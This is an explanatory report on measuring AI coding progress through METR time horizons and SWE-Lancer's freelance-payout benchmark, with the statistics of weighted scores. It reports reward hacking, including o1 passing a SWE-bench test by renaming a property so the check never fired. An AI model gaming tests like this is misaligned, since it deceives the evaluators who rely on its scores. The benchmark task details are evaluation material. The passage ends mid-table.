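# Measuring AI progress in software work by freelance pay instead of human time

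## Two units for software work: hours and dollars

Software jobs range from fixing a typo to rebuilding a payment system, so measuring how much of this work AI can do requires a unit for the size of a job. Researchers use either the hours a skilled person would need or the dollars somebody paid a person to do the job. The best-known measurements in hours come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The best-known test in dollars is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI built in 2025 from freelance jobs. Hours are the more common unit, and understanding how they work makes the dollar scores easier to judge.

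### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. In software, a task might be to fix a faulty program, and the scoring rule might be a set of automated tests that the fixed program must pass.

Most systems tested on such benchmarks today are agents, which are AI models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal (a window for typed commands). An agent might open some files, change a few lines, run the program, read the error message and try again. A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs software, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands, shows it the results and stops it at some limit. The scaffold can affect a score even when the model stays the same. When METR (2026) switched to a new testing system in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks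 under both systems. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old one. METR thought the old scaffold had suited them slightly better.

The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of tasks completed, with each task counting equally. A pass rate of 40% means little to someone who does not know how hard the tasks were, and it cannot be compared with a pass rate on another benchmark. This is a frequent problem because the best systems soon pass nearly every task in a benchmark, and researchers then need a harder one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time to place a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025 on the same scale.

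### How METR computes a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with 50% probability. Estimating it requires timing many people on a set of tasks, having the AI attempt those tasks many times, and fitting a curve to the results.

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run up to thirty times faster takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues think tasks of around an hour are the shortest that could stand alone as economically relevant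 projects.

METR then paid professionals to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for its successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), which limits the effect of one very slow person. The mean excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no timings and used researchers' estimates instead.

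Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. METR staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. Write *t* for the human time of a task and *p* for the agent's probability of completing it:

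$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

For each agent, the fitting procedure picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the human time of a task doubles, *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Because the model uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two lowers the log-odds as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

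*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the fit with base-2 logarithms, as this report does. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes the same curve with natural logarithms, so a *β* from that note must be multiplied by 0.69 to match the one here.

Suppose an invented agent attempts five tasks eight times each, with these results:

| Human time of the task | Successes out of 8 | Probability on the fitted curve |
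|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 75% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 63% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 37% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 25% |

The best-fitting curve has *h* = 2 hours, which is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* = 0.54. At four hours, one doubling above the horizon, the log-odds are −0.54, which is a probability of 37%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.54 gives 2.57 doublings, so the 80% horizon is two hours halved 2.57 times, or about 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

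Real results are much more scattered than the invented ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore comes partly from varying results on the same task and partly from differences between tasks. Human time predicts difficulty on average, but there are many exceptions.

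The straight-line dependence on the logarithm of time is also an assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested it on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI was close to linear in log time over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling of the time horizon therefore does not always represent the same amount of progress. For example, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

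### The trend and the newest estimates

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models from 2019 to 2025 against their release dates. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons showed them doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The most recent models lay above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up in 2024.

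Later data supported this. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the horizon doubled every 131 days measured from 2023 and every 89 days measured from 2024. The old suite had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so part of the change comes from the tasks themselves.

The individual estimates are far less certain than the trend. The first four rows below are METR's figures from January 2026. The last row is the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

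| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

(Between the January and March figures METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.)

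The last interval is so wide because the suite was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. METR's March note shows how easily such estimates move. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Better results can also shorten the horizon. If Opus 4.6 is treated as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon drops from 12 hours to 9, because its few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

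In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The most recent figures come from a 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the results: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no error bars for the working-week figure, which is probably best treated as rough because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

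That weakness existed before November. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite. If every human time were too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too high by that factor as well, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found this pattern. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The check could not rule out an error that grows with task length, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger people, and such an error would change the trend as well.

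### What a time horizon does not mean

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the task takes a human, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

A time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with every shorter task. The invented agent above has a two-hour horizon but fails a quarter of the time on half-hour tasks. One of the 2025 paper's main authors later wrote, in a METR note on misreadings of the metric, that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The suite is much too small to measure a horizon at that success rate.

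The time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. METR's professionals worked without the background that an employee builds up over months on the same code. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix an issue than the people who maintained the code, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

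The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, since they are self-contained and most have a clear test of success. Faisal reports calculations by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam calculated that the 80% horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. According to the METR note, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

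Finally, many short tasks do not add up to a longer horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The horizon measures how large a single connected piece of work an AI can manage, not how much work of that size exists or what anyone would pay to have it done.

### The other unit

Pay can be added up across jobs. If ten jobs pay $100 each and an AI could have done seven of them, it could have done $700 of the $1,000 worth of work. A benchmark can therefore weight each task by its payout, the amount a human freelancer was paid for it. The resulting score, called the earn rate, is the total payout of the completed tasks divided by the total payout of all tasks.

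Freelance pay is appealing partly because it comes from a real transaction. Kwa and colleagues complain that benchmarks often consist of artificial tasks with no economic value, whereas a freelance job has value to the client who pays for it. The payout also exists before anyone builds a benchmark, so nobody has to hire professionals and time them. The METR note calls both building tasks and timing people "super expensive", and the expense grows with the length of the task. METR now has the fewest timings for long tasks, but a week-long freelance job has a price just as a one-hour job does.

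If every freelancer charged the same hourly rate, the choice of unit would hardly matter. At $50 an hour, a two-hour task would pay $100. METR's curve could be fitted to dollars instead of hours, with the same slope, to give a task-value horizon, the payout at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%. For the invented agent, it would be $100. The METR note predicted that a job's price would be a decent proxy for the engineer-hours in it, and offered no explanation for OpenAI's observation that price and AI success showed no correlation on SWE-Lancer. That leaves open whether hours and dollars measure the same thing, and whether AI progress looks the same in both.

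## How SWE-Lancer turns paid jobs into a test

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer on 18 February 2025. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had paid people a total of $1 million. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. Some fixes took 15 minutes and some features took several weeks, according to *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, a summary by DX, a company that studies programmers' productivity.

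Every job came from Expensify, which makes an app for managing expenses. The company develops the app in public and pays outsiders to work on it, which leaves a record of each job, including a description of the fault, the solutions freelancers proposed, the one Expensify picked and the price. Expensify puts the exact number of jobs at 1,488 and the lowest payout at $250, while OpenAI puts the lowest payout at $50.

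### One job, from posting to payout

The Decoder, an AI news site, described a $1,000 job to fix a bug that made users' profile pictures inconsistent across pages of the app.

A job like this begins on GitHub, the website that hosts Expensify's code. Expensify's *Getting Started*, a guide for outside contributors, explains the process, though it is newer than the benchmark's jobs and some rules may have been different then. The company posts a description of the fault and labels it as open to outsiders. Freelancers reply with proposals that restate the problem, trace it to particular lines of code and explain what they would change. A reviewer picks a proposal, and Expensify hires its author on Upwork. After being hired, the freelancer writes the fix, tests it on phones and computers, and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the app.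 Reviewers can ask for revisions. Expensify waits at least seven days after the fix has reached all users before paying, and longer if the fix has broken something else.

SWE-Lancer keeps each job's description and price but replaces most of the rest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a report released with that model, the model under test receives the text of the issue, the code from before the fix, and the goal of fixing the issue. The text describes how to reproduce the fault and what behaviour the company wanted. Working as an agent, the model searches and edits the files, then submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. Grading software then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has never seen.

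As Mishra (2025) explains in *OpenAI's SWE-Lancer Benchmark*, the model earns the payout only if every test passes. It gets either $1,000 or nothing for the avatar bug. Another job paid $16,000 for adding video playback to the app's web, iPhone, Android and desktop versions. If the tests cover all four, a patch that works on only three earns nothing. A freelancer who made that mistake would probably have heard about it from a reviewer and fixed it, but the standard score allows the model only one attempt.

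Before handing in its patch, the model can run a "user tool" that starts the app with the model's changes and clicks through it as a user would. The tool goes through the same steps as the grading software and takes three to four minutes, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, an independent version of the benchmark in a public library maintained with the UK's AI Security Institute. The model gets back a log of what happened and has to work out for itself whether the bug is gone.

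### What the tests check

Most earlier coding benchmarks relied on unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself and checks the output. For the avatar bug, one might call the function that looks up a user's picture and check that it returns the right file. That test would pass even if one page of the app never used the function and still showed an old picture.

An end-to-end test operates the whole app the way a user does. The Decoder reports that the test for the avatar bug logged in, uploaded profile pictures and interacted between accounts. The tests run on Playwright, a program that controls a web browser automatically, so they depend on what appears on the screen rather than on the code behind it. A model can therefore pass with a different fix from the freelancer's.

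End-to-end tests are also harder to cheat. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quoted OpenAI's example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects. The program checked an expression's "filterable" property and raised an error if the answer was no. OpenAI's model o1 put an underscore in front of the property's name. No expression has a property by that name, so the program used its default answer, yes, and never raised the error. A test that checks only for the error message could pass this patch, but a test that also uses the feature is more likely to catch it.

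Expensify's jobs came with prices but not with such tests, and writing them took a lot of skilled labour. DX reports that OpenAI paid 100 professional software engineers to write and check the tests, and the system card says each set went through three independent reviews.

Even a good end-to-end test doesn't check everything Expensify paid for. The company's reviewers read the code as well as trying the app, and they can reject a working fix that would be hard to maintain. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. They rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. The reasons they could give were that the fix failed at its main purpose, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor. SWE-Lancer's tests should catch more of the first two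 problems than unit tests do, but they can't detect poor code that works. The benchmark is therefore more lenient than Expensify about code quality, though it is stricter in allowing no revisions.

### Tasks that consist of choosing a proposal

The avatar bug is an individual-contributor task, so the model must write the code itself. The full set has 764 of these, worth $414,775. The other 724 are management tasks, worth $585,225, in which the model writes no code. It receives a description of a fault, the proposals that freelancers posted for fixing it, and the code from before the fix, which it can look through. It must pick the best proposal, and its answer counts as correct if it matches the choice of the manager who made the original hire.

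One management task concerns a feature for inserting images on iPhones. According to The Decoder, the model had to weigh how well each proposal handled different clipboard formats, whether it minimised permission requests, and how closely it followed the phone's normal behaviour. TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025) points out that several proposals can be technically correct, so the model may need to understand the whole codebase to pick the best one.

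The manager's choice may not be the right answer. Mishra reports that OpenAI had experienced engineers check the original choices, and they agreed 99% of the time. This is surprisingly high for decisions where more than one option can be correct, and it would be less impressive if the engineers already knew which proposal had won.

Management tasks differ from individual-contributor tasks in two ways that affect the dollar score. First, a model can get some of them right by luck. Random guessing among four proposals succeeds a quarter of the time, while random code practically never passes an end-to-end test. Second, the payout was for writing the code, not for choosing a proposal. According to OpenAI, it is the amount paid to the freelancer who completed the job. A model that picks the right proposal for a $1,000 job is therefore credited with $1,000, although no manager was paid that much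 to pick it.

Management tasks also pay more, averaging about $810 compared with $540 for individual-contributor tasks. OpenAI's *SWELancer-Benchmark* (2025), the public repository for the code and data, offers a shorter version of the benchmark with only the tasks worth more than $1,000. Management tasks make up 113 of the 174 tasks in that version.

### The first results

For the February 2025 release, OpenAI tested its own GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It published only a subset of the tasks, called SWE-Lancer Diamond, which accounts for about half of the total pay. Most later scores refer to that subset. Claude did best, passing 26.2% of individual-contributor tasks and 44.9% of management tasks on Diamond and earning $208,050 of a possible $500,800. o1 passed 16.5% of the individual-contributor tasks, and GPT-4o passed 8.0%.

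On the full set, Claude earned about $403,000 of the $1 million, o1 $380,000 and GPT-4o $304,000. These totals became the main result reported. For example, McKay's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* lists "just over 40%" of the million as a key point, and mentions only later, without figures, that models did worse when they had to write code.

Separating the two kinds of task changes the picture a good deal. A row from OpenAI's results that a Hacker News commenter quoted gives Claude's earnings on the individual-contributor tasks in Diamond. Subtracting them from the totals leaves the management tasks:

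| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Diamond | Earned | Available | Earn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual-contributor tasks | $58,000 | $236,000 | 24.5% |
| Management tasks | about $150,000 | about $265,000 | about 57% |
| Both | $208,050 | $500,800 | 41.5% |

Nearly three quarters of the money Claude earned came from choosing between proposals that people had written, so someone who read "40% of freelance work" as 40% of the programming would overestimate Claude's share by more than half. The gap is even larger for GPT-4o, which passed only 8% of the individual-contributor tasks in Diamond but earned 30% of the money in the full set, presumably mostly from management tasks.

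A combined total can also put models in the wrong order for someone who cares about programming. Nine days after the release, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 had earned $41,625 on individual-contributor tasks and $144,500 on management tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that o4-mini had earned $56,375 on individual-contributor tasks and at most $14,250 on management tasks. GPT-4.5 earned far more in total, $186,125 to at most $70,625, but o4-mini earned more from programming. OpenAI said o4-mini often misdiagnosed the bug and so chose the wrong proposal. That may not fully explain its low management earnings, because $14,250 is only about 5% of the money available for management tasks. Guessing at random would have earned more unless the typical job had close to twenty proposals.

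By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped combining the two kinds of task. Its *GPT-5* system card reports only the pass rate on individual-contributor tasks and omits management tasks and dollar earnings.

In a passage quoted by TechTalks, the OpenAI researchers described how agents typically failed in 2025. The agents found the relevant file and function quickly, often far faster than a person would, but then failed to see how the problem extended across several files and fixed a symptom instead of the cause. More computation improved the results. Letting o1 reason for longer raised its pass rate on individual-contributor tasks from 9.3% to 16.5%. Giving it seven attempts instead of one nearly tripled the share of tasks it solved at least once, though this helps only a client who can tell which of the seven patches works.

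### The narrow source of the jobs

The tasks come from one company's app, so they cover a small part of software work. Mishra lists this as a limitation of the benchmark and notes that infrastructure work, such as running servers and databases, is underrepresented. A Hacker News commenter added that the tasks involve only JavaScript and the closely related TypeScript, and that the great majority concern the part of the app that users see. The same commenter thought this was no worse than other well-known benchmarks, which also cover only one or two languages.

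The jobs aren't a random sample of Expensify's own work. naterush, in *naterush's Shortform*, looked at some of the original discussions and found Expensify staff asking each other whether a problem was self-contained enough to give to an outsider. Problems that required a lot of inside knowledge would have stayed with employees. naterush reports that OpenAI considers its tasks less filtered than those of SWE-bench Verified, which can only use fixes that came with automatic tests. Writing new tests removed that filter, but Expensify had already applied another before OpenAI saw the jobs.

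Expensify's way of hiring probably also makes the tasks easier than typical freelance work. As another Hacker News commenter argued, few clients write down exactly what is wrong, how to reproduce it and what should happen instead. A model that does well with descriptions this detailed may still do badly with a client who has only a vague idea of what they want.

Other design features made the tasks harder for the models than for the freelancers. The models couldn't ask questions or see the comments under the original issue, which in the three issues naterush sampled included design work on how to build the solution. About three quarters of the issues had screenshots or videos, often of the solution, which the models didn't see either. OpenAI's repository now includes a program for downloading the videos, for models that can watch them. naterush expected a better-equipped agent to score much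 higher. In the February 2025 results, these handicaps at least partly offset the favourable selection of jobs, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

A more damaging objection is that the tasks may not be the original jobs. According to OpenAI's system cards, each task starts from the codebase as it was before the fix. A Hacker News commenter who went through 20 to 30 of the tasks disputed this, writing that many start from a much later version of the app, with a simplified imitation of the old bug added. In one job, Expensify had been checking postcodes from every country against a single pattern, and the freelancer had to write separate patterns for different countries. According to the commenter, the benchmark's version already had the separate patterns, and only two of them had been altered. In another task, the inserted code returned an empty list, with a code comment saying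 this was intentional.

If this is common, it undermines the dollar score in particular. The price of the postcode job reflects the work of writing the patterns, and a model that repairs two of them hasn't done that work. A pass rate would still measure how many of these bugs a model can fix, but the payouts would have been set for different tasks. Anyone can look up the commenter's examples in the public repository. The further claim that most of the bugs are very easy is harder to believe, since the best model of the time failed on three quarters of them, although unclear instructions or unreliable tests could explain some of those failures.

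### Public answers

Expensify's discussions and code are on the public web, where AI companies collect training data. A model may therefore have read the solution to a task before attempting it. This problem, called contamination, would make a score reflect memory instead of skill. Management tasks look especially vulnerable, because the answer is which proposal won, and the original discussion shows that.

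In reply, OpenAI compared how models did on tasks completed before and after their training data cutoffs, according to both Mishra and a Hacker News commenter. Only the earlier tasks could have been in the training data, so models should have done better on them if memorization mattered much. OpenAI found no clear sign that they did.

This is reasonable evidence about the three models that OpenAI tested, but it doesn't carry over to newer ones. All the tasks are from before February 2025, so there are no later tasks to compare with for a model whose training data extends past that date. Experience with SWE-bench Verified, which also uses public code, suggests that newer models are more likely to have seen the tasks in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's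 wording for some tasks. A high SWE-Lancer score from a 2026 model needs a similar check before it counts as evidence of skill.

If the commenter is right that OpenAI replaced the original bugs with imitations, contamination should matter less for the individual-contributor tasks, since a memorized fix for the old bug might not repair the new one. The replacement would make no difference to the management tasks, which use the original proposals.

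An agent with internet access could also look up the answer during the test. Mishra says testers should switch off browsing and search the results for signs of cheating. Switching off browsing was awkward in the original version because the app itself needed an internet connection to run.

### Changes to the tasks

OpenAI removed that requirement in a version of the dataset dated 17 July 2025. OpenAI said it did this to make scores more consistent, because the connection had been a main source of variation. A test that depends on outside servers can fail when a server is slow, even if the patch is good.

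The set of tasks has also changed. Inspect Evals lists 198 individual-contributor tasks and 265 management tasks in the current Diamond set and notes that the total differs from the original. It excludes three of the individual-contributor tasks as faulty, leaving 460 tasks. Dollar totals are sensitive to such changes. Removing a single $16,000 job would cut the original $500,800 total by more than 3%, as much as removing 32 jobs at $500 each. Comparing a total from early 2025 with one from a later version therefore requires knowing which tasks each includes.

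Scores can also differ because of the scaffold. OpenAI used an internal one for its published scores and warns that the public version may not be exactly the same. When Inspect Evals ran GPT-4o on 100 of the management tasks, the model got 46% right, compared with the 37% OpenAI had reported. With only 100 tasks, the gap could be luck, but it could also come from the scaffold or the revised tasks. OpenAI keeps the February 2025 tasks and code in a separate branch of its repository, so researchers can still run the original version to compare a new model with the first results.

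## How weighting by payout changes a score

OpenAI has reported SWE-Lancer results both as a pass rate and as money earned, and the two can differ widely. An agent that fixes many cheap bugs gets a high pass rate but earns little. An exact formula gives the gap between the scores and shows when prices matter. Weighting by payout also makes a score noisier, because a few expensive jobs can determine it.

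### The earn rate and the pass rate

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks. Write *wᵢ* for the payout of task *i*, and let *sᵢ* be 1 if the AI completes the task and 0 if it fails. The pass rate *P* and the earn rate *E* are then

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i \qquad\qquad E = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The covariance of payout and success measures whether they rise and fall together. With *w̄* for the mean payout, it is

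$$\operatorname{cov}(w,s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)(s_i - P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i s_i \;-\; \bar w P$$

All the payouts together come to *n* times *w̄*, so dividing the right-hand side by *w̄* gives *E* − *P*. Therefore

$$E = P + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

The earn rate is higher than the pass rate if the AI does better on higher-paying jobs than on lower-paying ones, and lower if it does worse. If payout and success are unrelated, the two scores are equal, however much the payouts vary. Equivalently, the earn rate divided by the pass rate equals the mean payout of the completed jobs divided by the mean payout of all jobs. This form is easier to use with published results.

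Economists call the same identity the Olley–Pakes decomposition and use it to study industries. An industry's average productivity, weighted by market share, equals the simple average across firms plus a covariance term, which is positive when more productive firms are also larger. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) applies the decomposition to Indonesian firms.

An invented benchmark of ten jobs shows how much an agent's pass rate can differ from its share of the total pay. Eight jobs pay $250 each, one pays $2,000 and one pays $16,000, for a total of $20,000 and a mean of $2,000. A small-job agent that completes only the eight $250 jobs passes 80% of the jobs but earns 10% of the pay. A big-job agent that completes only the $16,000 job passes 10% but earns 80%. The covariance between passing a job and its payout is −$1,400 for the small-job agent and +$1,400 for the big-job agent. Dividing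 it by the mean payout gives the share of pay minus the pass rate, which is −70 points for the first agent and +70 for the second.

The gaps in real results are smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) lists pass rates and earnings for three models on SWE-Lancer Diamond. Dividing the earnings by the $500,800 available gives the earn rates:

| Model | Pass rate | Earned | Earn rate | Difference |
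|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 32.6% | $186,125 | 37.2% | +4.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | $138,750 | 27.7% | +4.4 points |
| o3-mini | 10.8% | $89,625 | 17.9% | +7.1 points |

The models rank in the same order by tasks passed and by money earned, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-4o passed more than twice as many tasks as o3-mini but earned only about 55% more. The jobs o3-mini completed paid 66% more than the average job.

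GPT-4.5's advantage under payout weighting came entirely from choosing proposals for well-paid jobs, not from being better at expensive programming. In OpenAI's results for each kind of task, it passed 20% of individual-contributor tasks and earned about 18% of the money available for them. It passed 44% of management tasks and earned about 55% of the money for those. A difference in average pay between the two kinds doesn't explain the advantage, because management tasks made up about 53% of the money in Diamond and, judging by how the two pass rates combine, about the same share of the tasks. Correct choices on two or three of the best-paid jobs could account for the extra management earnings of about $28,000.

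### The effective number of tasks

When a few jobs hold much of the money, the earn rate depends mostly on those jobs. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this in 1965:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This effective number of tasks is roughly how many equally weighted tasks would give a score of the same precision. With equal payouts, it is *n*. In the ten-job example, the square of the total payout is 400 million and the sum of the squared payouts is 260.5 million, so dividing the first by the second gives an effective number of about 1.5. When a few large weights dominate, the effective number is about the number of those weights, an approximation given in *MDRefine* (2024), which uses the measure for molecular simulations.

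SWE-Lancer has far more tasks, but weighting by payout still considerably reduces the effective number. Even if every other job in the full set had paid the same amount, the $32,000 job alone would reduce the effective number from 1,488 to about 600. The true figure must be lower because the other payouts also vary widely.

### Error bars

A score's standard error is, roughly, how far it typically falls from the score that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. If an agent has the same independent chance *p* of completing each task, the standard errors of the two scores are

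$$\text{SE}(P) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(E) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of the ten jobs, the standard error is 16 points for its pass rate and 40 points for its earn rate. By the same formulas, error bars on the full SWE-Lancer set should be at least one and a half times as wide for the earn rate as for the pass rate.

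The earn rate in the example is more erratic than even 40 points suggests. An agent that completes the $16,000 job earns at least 80% of the total pay, and one that fails it earns at most 20%, so no score in between is possible. An error bar around 50% would mostly cover scores that the agent cannot get.

Kish's formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the results, as *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, points out. A more general estimate of the standard error, which survey statisticians use for weighted averages, drops this assumption:

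$$\text{SE}(E) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,(s_i - E)^2}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the small-job agent, the formula gives about 9 points around a score of 10%. This understates the uncertainty, because success on the one large job would have raised the score to 90%. The formula works well with many tasks of moderate weight. With an effective number of 1.5, it is better to report what happened on the largest jobs and recalculate the score without them.

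A model might also fail two jobs for the same reason, perhaps because both involve the same part of Expensify's app. Those jobs then provide less evidence than two unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with this by grouping related questions into clusters and adding a term for how strongly results within a cluster are correlated. If the results within each cluster are always the same, each cluster counts as a single observation. Ignoring such problems seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

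Running the agent several times reduces only part of the noise. OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5 come from one attempt per task, and OpenAI warned that they might vary significantly between runs. For the agent with even odds on every job, averaging eight runs would cut the run-to-run variation in its score from 40 points to 14. Averaging would give a more precise estimate of the agent's chances on this particular $16,000 job, but no information about how it would do on another.

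A benchmark builder with a large pool of priced jobs can avoid much of the problem by drawing jobs with probability proportional to their payouts. A $16,000 job is then 64 times as likely to be picked as a $250 job, and the unweighted pass rate on the drawn jobs estimates the earn rate on the whole pool. This requires a pool with many expensive jobs and the money to write tests for them.

### Comparing two models

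Two models that attempt the same tasks should be compared task by task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the paired standard error comes from the differences between the models' results on each question. Tasks that both models pass or both fail give a difference of zero, so they add little noise. The same method works for an earn rate if each difference is multiplied by the task's payout.

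Pairing two agents' results job by job doesn't help when one job carries most of the weight. Suppose both agents complete the eight $250 jobs, but only the first completes the $16,000 job and only the second completes the $2,000 job. Both pass 90% of the jobs, but the first earns 90% of the total payout and the second earns 20%. After the eight shared successes cancel, the 70-point gap comes from two jobs, and each agent completed one of them. That is too little evidence to call either agent better.

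METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* recommended tracking either the earn rate or the unweighted pass rate on SWE-Lancer, after finding no significant link between price and o1's success. If there really is no link, the identity implies that both scores estimate the same quantity, and the pass rate does so with less noise. Weighting adds information only when success depends on price, so a benchmark should report both scores, preferably with results for each price range.

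### Other ways to weight tasks

Payout is only one possible weight. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, says that anyone using weights must state where they come from, whether they apply to whole tasks or to requirements within a task, and how the result is normalized. A headline such as "$186,125 earned" does not meet the last condition unless the reader also knows the total payout available.

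The table applies six weightings to the ten-job example, using more invented figures for working hours and market spending. The $250 jobs took people 5 hours each, the $2,000 job took 30 hours and the $16,000 job took 130. In the wider market, clients spend 50% of their money on small fixes like the $250 jobs, 30% on medium-sized features and 20% on large projects.

| Weight | Small-job agent | Big-job agent | Effective number of tasks |
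|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 10% | 10 |
| Logarithm of payout in dollars | 72% | 16% | 9.6 |
| Job type's share of market spending | 50% | 20% | 6.2 |
| Square root of payout | 42% | 42% | 4.4 |
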